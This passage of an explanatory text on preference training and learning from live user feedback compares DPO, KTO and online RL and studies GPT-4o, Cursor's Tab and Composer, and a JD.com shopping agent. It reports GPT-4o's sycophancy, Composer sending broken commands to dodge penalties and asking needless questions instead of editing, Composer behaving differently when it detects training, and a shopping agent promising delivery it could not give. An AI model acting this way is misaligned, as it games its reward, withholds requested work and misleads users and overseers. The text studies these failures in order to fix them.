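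KTO's update shrinks toward zero when the log-ratio is very far above or below z, so a "good" label on an answer that the policy has learned to avoid has little effect. This limits the damage from mistaken labels, but a correct label on a difficult example can also have little effect. DPO's update, by contrast, is largest when the policy's ranking of a pair strongly disagrees with the label, even if the label is mistaken.

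On one set of comparisons, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of GSM8K problems and one trained with DPO solved 40.0%. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. However, a later study, Li's *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), found no consistent advantage for KTO. Li trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes with the same software and data. With 1.5 billion parameters, KTO scored 51.2% on GSM8K and DPO 49.1%, but with 7 billion, DPO led by 83.9% to 80.2%. Li also tested 19 alternatives to DPO's loss, including KTO, at the smaller size and found none significantly better than plain DPO.

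### Comparisons with online RL

In theory, fitting a separate reward model shouldn't help. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that DPO and the two-stage method lead to the same policy when the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions and training finds the exact optimum. A reward model also can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons used to fit it.

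In practice, the two-stage method often does somewhat better. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by training the 13-billion-parameter model Tülu 2 with each on the same five datasets and testing the results on 11 benchmarks. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's. PPO scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

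The choice of comparisons mattered much more. Across 14 datasets, the average score of models trained with DPO ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. The best dataset consisted of judgements by a language model. The worst contained volunteers' votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and training on them lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) puts the cost of PPO training at four to eight times that of DPO, and recommends PPO mainly when the saved comparisons cover too little of what the policy needs to learn.

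Li found a larger gap in favour of online RL, which trains on answers that the policy generates during training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 58.0% on GSM8K when trained with a variant of GRPO, 8.9 points more than with DPO. But DPO was slightly ahead at 0.5 billion parameters, and on MATH, a set of harder problems, five methods scored within 0.54 points of each other at 1.5 billion. Li did not test online RL on the 7-billion-parameter model, so the study doesn't show which method is better for larger models.

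*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) even reports a large advantage for DPO, which scored 78% on MATH after training on 7,500 examples, compared with 48% for GRPO. GRPO had reached 70% with only 500 examples. The paper's explanation is that GRPO increasingly practised problems it could already solve, while its groups of answers to unsolved problems were all wrong and so produced no update. ThinkingBox's training avoided this by replacing groups whose answers all received the same reward, so the result may be due more to how GRPO was run than to a general weakness of online RL.

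### When the saved answers are out of date

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that DPO trains only on the stored pairs and can do badly when the policy's own answers differ from the answers in those pairs. PEBBLE has a similar problem with stored clips of behaviour that the agent has since abandoned.

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios. Suppose they are −3 and −6 instead of +2 and −1. The difference is still 3, so the predicted preference is still 57% and the loss is still 0.55. But the policy is now 20 times less likely than the reference model to write the chosen answer, and 400 times less likely to write the rejected one. The lost probability has gone to other answers, which nobody has judged.

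*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes this problem in a model that produces audio settings in a fixed format. With a small β, the model trained with DPO did not reliably keep to the format. GRPO kept the policy to the format by giving each badly formatted answer a reward of −1 as soon as the policy produced it.

*P²-DPO* (2026) argues that DPO also learns very little from chosen answers that the reference model would almost never write, because their implicit reward can grow so large that the update vanishes. This can only happen later in training, since all log-ratios start at zero.

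Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested how much the source of the answers matters. They ran a close relative of DPO both offline and online, with the same loss. The offline version trained on saved pairs, while the online version trained on the policy's latest answers, ranked by a preference model fitted to the same saved pairs. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments, a separate "gold" model measured the results.

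The online version generally did better on all four datasets at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. The offline policies were better at recognising which of two answers people preferred, but they wrote worse answers. Neither the variety nor the quality of the saved answers convincingly explained the gap, but offline training improved when the saved answers resembled those of the starting policy.

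Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the answers were refreshed. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on maths problems and on ordinary user requests. A program checked the maths answers, and an existing reward model scored the others. For offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. The table shows accuracy on the maths test Math500 and the win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 judged answers to general requests:

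| Training | New answers from | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | the starting model only | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | a copy updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | the current policy | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | the current policy | 58.1% | 75.2% |

This is strong evidence that the age of the answers matters, because offline and online DPO used the same loss and the same judges. It also suggests that the answers don't have to come from the very latest version of the policy. On maths, updating the copy every 100 steps worked as well as updating it at every step, though on general requests updating it so rarely made training unstable. The AlpacaEval scores may include some reward hacking, since the reward model gave higher scores to long answers and the policy's answers became longer. But the benchmark corrects for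 length, and the gap was also large with a second judge.

In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), online DPO also beat offline DPO for image models, by 3 to 19 percentage points on each of the five measures of image quality.

### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues offer another explanation for the gap. They trained a reward model on the same comparisons of Reddit summaries that they used for offline DPO. The policy then generated 25 summaries for each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy on the best and worst. This produced better summaries than offline DPO with the same number of updates. It also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, without new human feedback.

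When Swamy and colleagues added prompts that nearly tripled the amount of new training data, the results barely changed, which suggests that new text is not useful in itself. They also found that the separate reward model predicted unseen preferences more accurately than DPO's implicit reward, although both started from the same network and used the same data.

They conclude that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network can learn to do it well from fewer comparisons. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that score well under a fairly simple reward model. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of many summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

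This explanation is incomplete, because in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment the offline pairs came from the same judges as the online ones. But it suggests a way to improve offline training. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) proposes first fitting a separate preference model, then training the policy to reproduce both that model's predicted probabilities and people's choices.

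### New judgements in every round

The usual answer to out-of-date pairs is online DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the loop:

1. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt.
2. A reward model scores them.
3. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one.
4. DPO updates the policy on these pairs, and the loop starts again.

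This is still simpler than PPO because it needs no value function, but it brings back the reward model that DPO was designed to avoid. People could judge the new pairs instead, but there would be many to judge. Lanchantin and colleagues' training on general requests ran for 1,500 steps and went through its 1,000 prompts about every 32 steps, which would have required judgements on roughly 47,000 pairs. Training would also have to wait for people after every step.

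*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained a model on preferences from a smaller one and warns that using such a judge online may work poorly unless the judge is updated along with the policy. This is another instance of the over-optimisation problem. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) adds that online preference training can only choose among answers the policy produces, so it is better at reshaping existing abilities than at adding new ones.

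Offline training remains attractive when each attempt is expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained an agent for long research tasks on about 21,000 saved pairs of attempts instead of running new ones for reinforcement learning. It kept a pair only if the chosen attempt scored higher than the rejected one.

### How recent open models use DPO

Some developers use DPO and then reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that learned first from example answers, then from preference pairs with DPO, and finally through reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Reinforcement learning brought larger gains after DPO than it did directly after training on example answers. The institute's earlier Tülu 3 went through the same three stages. KTO appears in more specialised work, such as *MR-Align* (2025), which uses it to make reasoning models more factual.

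The pairs in these systems don't necessarily contain human feedback. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of Olmo 3's pairs matched an answer from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and the larger model's answer automatically counted as better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more contained longer conversations.

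This approach, called delta learning, relies on the difference in quality between the two answers, so the chosen answer doesn't have to be excellent. But the policy can also learn any other difference between the two models. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model goes along with a user's mistaken opinion, more than doubled after the DPO stage and stayed high through reinforcement learning. Training only on the automatically labelled pairs raised the rate more than training only on the GPT-judged ones.

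Other developers can reuse such a dataset. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on preference pairs made for Olmo 3. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. DPO at first made Instella-MoE less accurate, although the same procedure caused no such problem in a model without these sub-networks. DPO improved Instella-MoE's answers only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread work evenly among the sub-networks.

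## User reactions in live products: ChatGPT and Cursor

The judgements used in InstructGPT and DPO came mostly from people or models whose task was to judge. A product with millions of users also collects reactions from people who are using it to do something else. Some users rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and KTO could use these ratings without pairing the answer with another one. Implicit feedback, which is behaviour that engineers interpret as a judgement, is much more common. A programmer who keeps an edit probably found it useful, and one who replies "that's still broken" probably didn't.

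Such reactions are cheap and concern real tasks. But engineers have to decide what each reaction means, and many users don't react at all.

### Thumbs-up and thumbs-down in GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

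OpenAI trains these updates as it trained InstructGPT, first on examples of good answers and then with reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward model presumably predicts these ratings for new answers, but OpenAI doesn't describe this step.

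OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Suppose a user plans to leave a steady job to sell an untested product, and the two signals score two possible answers like this:

| Answer | Primary reward | Thumbs reward | Total with 20% weight on thumbs | Total with 50% weight on thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
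| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the thumbs signal has more than 37.5% of the weight. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. The example shows how a signal can change the policy's behaviour even if every rating is sincere, because users may like an answer that gives them bad advice.

It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings, because the same update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes may have combined to cause sycophancy, though each had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

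### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI A/B tests a new version before release by giving it to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users' reactions. The measures include thumbs ratings, choices between two answers and usage patterns. OpenAI therefore evaluated the update partly with the same kind of feedback it had used for training. If users rate agreeable answers too highly, that bias raises both the reward and the test result.

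OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder, summarising a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called it too sycophantic and that managers overruled them. The version had won its A/B test because people came back to ChatGPT more often.

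On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours and was possible because OpenAI still had the old weights.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change may help with answers that people like immediately and regret later. But how often users return is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up, and according to The Decoder it favoured the sycophantic version.

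### When Tab should make a suggestion

Programmers' reactions are often easier to interpret, because it is clear whether the code stays in the project. Cursor is a code editor with built-in language models. In August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed its purchase of the company. The product became Grok Build in November, as Bonifacic reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The training methods described here date from before the purchase.

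Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and can show its prediction as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. In 2025, it handled over 400 million requests a day. Too many bad suggestions distract programmers, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

One solution is a separate filter. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had used a small model with 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. It hid any suggestion that scored below 15%. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how Cursor instead trained Tab itself with policy gradients. They illustrate the method with these rewards:

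| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The user accepts the suggestion | +0.75 |
| The user rejects it | −0.25 |
| Tab shows nothing | 0 |

If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive only when p is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, so training makes it more likely. At a 10% chance, the average is −0.15, so showing nothing is better. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's length and whether Tab can jump to other places in the code.

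The policy receives only the rewards and never has to output the probability p. Jackson and colleagues rely on training to give it some internal estimate of whether acceptance is likely enough.

The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so nearly all of the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted suggestions.

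### What counts as a rejection

Cursor's post doesn't define a rejection, but RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) gives an exact rule from an open reproduction of the method. RLinf, a software framework for reinforcement learning, received its data from a modified version of Continue, an open-source coding assistant. If the programmer presses Tab, the software reports an acceptance. If the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, it reports a rejection. With Cursor's illustrative rewards, a record might look like this:

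| Field | Saved value |
|---|---|
| State | the code before and after the cursor |
| Action | the text of the suggestion |
| Reaction | accepted = False |
| Reward | −0.25 |

A rejection could mean that the suggestion was wrong, that a phone call interrupted the programmer, or that the programmer read the suggestion and typed a similar line by hand. A programmer may also accept a suggestion and delete the code a minute later. Engineers can change the rule for assigning labels, but correcting old records requires information that an accepted-or-rejected label doesn't contain.

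Because the training is on-policy, each record also becomes stale quickly. Cursor therefore had to release each new version of Tab to users to collect data for the next update. A full cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours.

RLinf used PPO instead of GRPO because GRPO requires a group of answers to the same prompt, but a programmer reacts to only one suggestion. Its version of PPO has no value function and uses the reward from that single reaction, which makes the updates noisier.

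RLinf did not have enough real users to test the full loop, so a language model rated each completion from 0 to 10 instead. The average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 4.5 to 6.9. A 32-billion-parameter model from the same family scored 6.5. This shows that the software and the algorithm work together, but it does not show that programmers would have accepted more suggestions.

### Composer's five-hour cycle

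Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can read and edit files and run commands. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the agent attempts each task several times and receives a reward for the quality of the solution, with extra rewards and penalties for things like coding style and unfinished to-do lists.

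A programmer's computer is much easier to simulate than the programmer. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor also explains that the model can sometimes detect a fake environment, and that it behaves differently in training than in real use.

Cursor therefore added training on live interactions, which it calls real-time RL. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe the cycle as of March 2026:

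1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, a saved version of the model's weights.
2. Cursor's software converts billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. The training algorithm updates all the weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its tests, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
5. If the tests show no significant decline, Cursor releases the checkpoint to users, and the cycle starts again.

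One cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the model being trained. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would make over-optimisation more likely. The logs can still be used to train later models. *SpaceXAI collaborates with AI coding startup on legal-focused artificial intelligence model* (So, 2026) reports that Grok 4.5 was trained on "trillions of tokens of Cursor data", including records of how users worked with their code.

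Cursor tested real-time RL on Composer 1.5 with users who let the editor choose their model:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Response time | −10.3% |

An edit that stays in the code is better evidence of quality than a key press, because the programmer has had time to run the code. But part of Composer's reward also depends on its edits, so the test may share some of the reward's errors, as OpenAI's test did. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

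The changes are small, which helps explain why real-time RL needs so much data. If half of all edits stayed in the code before training and the change is relative, the share would rise to 51.14%. A test would need about 15,000 edits in each group for this difference to be twice its standard error.

### Broken tool calls and unnecessary questions

Composer acts by sending commands to tools, for example to open a file. Cursor's software originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so those attempts never received a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to send invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

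Suppose rewards average zero across all tasks, a success earns +1 and a failure −1. On a certain kind of hard task, Composer succeeds 20% of the time, so a genuine attempt earns

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6

on average. Training then makes genuine attempts at such tasks less likely. A discarded example causes no update at all, but the probabilities of all actions must add up to 100%, so the probability of a broken command rises as that of a genuine attempt falls, although nothing has rewarded it.

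Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken commands as negative examples. If a broken command earns −1, a genuine attempt that earns −0.6 is again the better choice.

ThinkingBox also leaves out of its results any attempt in which a server breaks down. That is safe as long as the agent can't cause the breakdown. Composer controlled whether its commands were valid, so it could also control which of its failures the training software counted.

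In the other failure, which was harder to spot, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, since it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that the incentive to ask never weakened, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the rate of editing, but did not publish the new formula.

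A simplified reward shows why Composer might ask questions instead of making edits. If an edit earns +1 when the user keeps it and −1 when the user undoes it, its expected reward is 2p − 1, where p is the chance that the user keeps it. A question earns 0, so Composer earns more by asking whenever p is below 50%. One possible remedy is to subtract 0.3 for each question, which lowers the threshold to 35%.

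Tab also receives a reward of 0 when it makes no suggestion. The effect is desirable there because the programmer simply keeps typing, whereas a programmer who asks Composer for an edit and gets a question still has no edit.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking both more likely and easier to catch. The agent can exploit any part of the system that turns behaviour into a reward, but users notice when it fails to do their work, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. The claim that users will catch reward hacking is plausible for code that doesn't run, but less convincing for flattery, which ChatGPT's users rewarded. Cursor also discovered that its agent was asking too many questions from its own monitoring, not from a fall in the reward.

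### Hints in place of a single score

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains that a long attempt can contain hundreds of tool calls, so one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final reward.

For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added a training method that uses written hints. If the model tried to call a tool that doesn't exist, for example, the software inserts a list of the available tools just before the mistake. With this hint in its context, the model gives the nonexistent tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher probability. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint, but only for that turn. Engineers call this on-policy distillation because one version of the model teaches another using text that the learner produced.

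*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses records from Jingyan, a shopping assistant on the Chinese retail site JD.com. Its method, LOFA, trains Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, first on what customers bought and then on the hints they typed after an unsatisfactory answer.

The purchase data contains 7,001 sessions, of which 6,303 were for training. The agent reads a saved conversation and the products found by the search tool, then writes a ranked list of recommendations. If the product that the customer bought is in position k among the first ten, the reward is

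1 / log₂(k + 1).

A list earns a reward of 1 if it ranks the purchased product first, 0.63 if second and 0.5 if third. It earns 0 if the product is missing from the top ten, and a badly formatted answer earns −1. Unlike a reaction to one of Tab's suggestions, a saved purchase can be used to score any number of new lists, so Zhang and colleagues could use GRPO with groups of five lists.

For the typed corrections, another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, read each customer's next message, sorted it into a category and explained what had probably gone wrong. This produced 8,249 examples:

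| Customer's reaction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adds a requirement that the agent could have inferred | 5,413 |
| Rejects the suggestions without giving a reason | 1,987 |
| Points out that the agent ignored a stated requirement | 673 |
| Reveals a preference by comparing products | 176 |

The teacher is Qwen3-8B with the old answer, the customer's reaction and the explanation added to its prompt. The learner's prompt contains only the information the agent would have when answering. The learner writes a new answer, and training reduces the KL divergence between its probabilities and the teacher's at every token.

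Suppose a customer wants delivery today. At some point in the answer, the learner gives "tomorrow" a probability of 60% and "today" 40%, while the teacher gives them 10% and 90%. The divergence at that token is

0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 0.75.

If training moves the learner's probabilities to 20% and 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. A single complaint can therefore affect every token of an answer, whereas a purchase gives one number for the whole list.

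### What the shopping agent learned

Zhang and colleagues tested the rankings on 698 purchase sessions and the replies on 812 examples of dissatisfied customers. For the replies, DeepSeek-V3.2 judged whether the new answer resolved the problem:

| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Purchased product in top ten | Problem resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54–55% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
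| Corrections only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then corrections | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Training on purchases greatly improved the rankings, but the replies improved mainly with training on corrections. With 812 examples, the standard error of a success rate is about 1.7 percentage points, so the small gain in replies from purchases alone could be due to chance. The evidence on replies is also weaker because DeepSeek-V3.2 both supplied the explanations used in training and judged the results.

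One of the study's examples shows the risk. A customer asked for a men's outfit that could arrive the same day. The original assistant listed several outfits, including ones from NASA MARVEL and PLAYBOY, all marked as arriving the next day. The trained model also listed outfits from these two brands but assured the customer that fast delivery was available, and the judge counted the problem as resolved. If these were the same products, the model had learned to promise what the customer wanted to hear.

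No customers used the trained agent, so the study doesn't show whether it would lead to more purchases or fewer complaints.

### Missing reactions

Customers can buy only products they have found. If the best product never appeared in the search results, whatever the customer bought instead counts as the right answer in the purchase data. The data also excludes everyone who left without buying.

The data on corrections includes unsuccessful sessions, but Zhang and colleagues discard examples in which the customer changed the subject or gave up shopping, because these reveal little about the recommendations. The agent can't exploit this in a single round of training on old records. But if the company repeatedly retrained the agent on its own conversations, answers that drove customers away would produce fewer negative examples than answers that made them complain, much as Composer's broken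 commands hid its failures.

Tab gets no feedback on the suggestions it chooses not to show, because nobody can accept or reject them. If it stopped making suggestions of a certain kind altogether, it could not learn that programmers had started to want them. Policy-gradient methods choose actions partly at random, which leaves some chance of showing such suggestions again, but that chance shrinks as the policy becomes less random.

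The main problem with voluntary ratings is that satisfied and dissatisfied users can respond at different rates. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers satisfy the user and 400 don't. If 1% of satisfied users press thumbs-up and 5% of dissatisfied users press thumbs-down, the database contains 6 positive ratings and 20 negative ones, so only 23% are positive. Now suppose the model starts to flatter people, and 5% of satisfied users press thumbs-up. There are then 30 positive ratings and still 20 negative ones, so 60% are positive, even though no more users are satisfied than before.

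TAMER ignores silence rather than treating it as a rating of zero. But leaving out silent users doesn't make the users who give ratings representative. Collecting more ratings would reduce random noise in these percentages without changing the bias.

### Learning after release

Most developers train a policy, release it and leave it unchanged until the next version. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that an agent should keep learning after release if it still receives a reliable reward and its environment is too complex for it to find the best policy in advance. Conditions change after release for several reasons:

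- The agent's own actions affect its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes people's tastes.
- Outside conditions change, such as the software libraries that programmers use.
- The designers' goals change, for example because of new safety rules.
- The agent meets situations that its training didn't cover.

The ride-hailing company Lyft is another example, alongside Tab. In 2021, Lyft began using live results to update how it matches drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver and so changes which matches are possible next. Lyft reported millions of additional rides a year and more than $30 million in additional annual revenue. Before releasing the system worldwide, it ran experiments that alternated between the old and new methods.

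These cases show that live feedback can improve a product, but they are weaker evidence that learning should never stop. Cursor compared the new Tab model with its predecessor, not with a model that had trained on the same reactions and then stayed fixed. Behdin and colleagues compare a fixed policy with one that keeps learning, using a simulated pendulum whose joint gradually rusts. The fixed policy fails as friction builds up. That result supports continued learning, but the pendulum's reward doesn't depend on human approval.

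Behdin and colleagues also acknowledge that rewards after release may be rare, delayed, misleading or absent. They limit their argument to rewards they think developers can trust, such as clicks, revenue and acceptance rates. The GPT-4o update suggests caution even with these, since a company can measure precisely how often users approve of an answer without learning whether it was good for them.

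Another objection is that developers can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy also becomes less safe as the world changes. They recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner goes wrong.

Fast updates make such monitoring harder. OpenAI took about three days from the start of its rollout to its first correction, long enough for 14 of Composer's five-hour cycles. If each checkpoint were 1% worse than the last on some quality, each drop might be too small to distinguish from noise in a test, but the fourteenth checkpoint would be 13% worse than the original. Comparing each checkpoint with a fixed older version as well as its predecessor would make this drift easier to detect.

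Cursor expects its agents to work for hours before a user sees the result. Feedback would be rarer but clearer, because the user would judge finished work instead of one edit. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for individual organisations. A small organisation may not produce enough reactions for this. At 1,000 edits a day, it would take a month to collect the 30,000 edits needed to detect an improvement like the one Cursor measured, and by then the code and people's habits may have changed.
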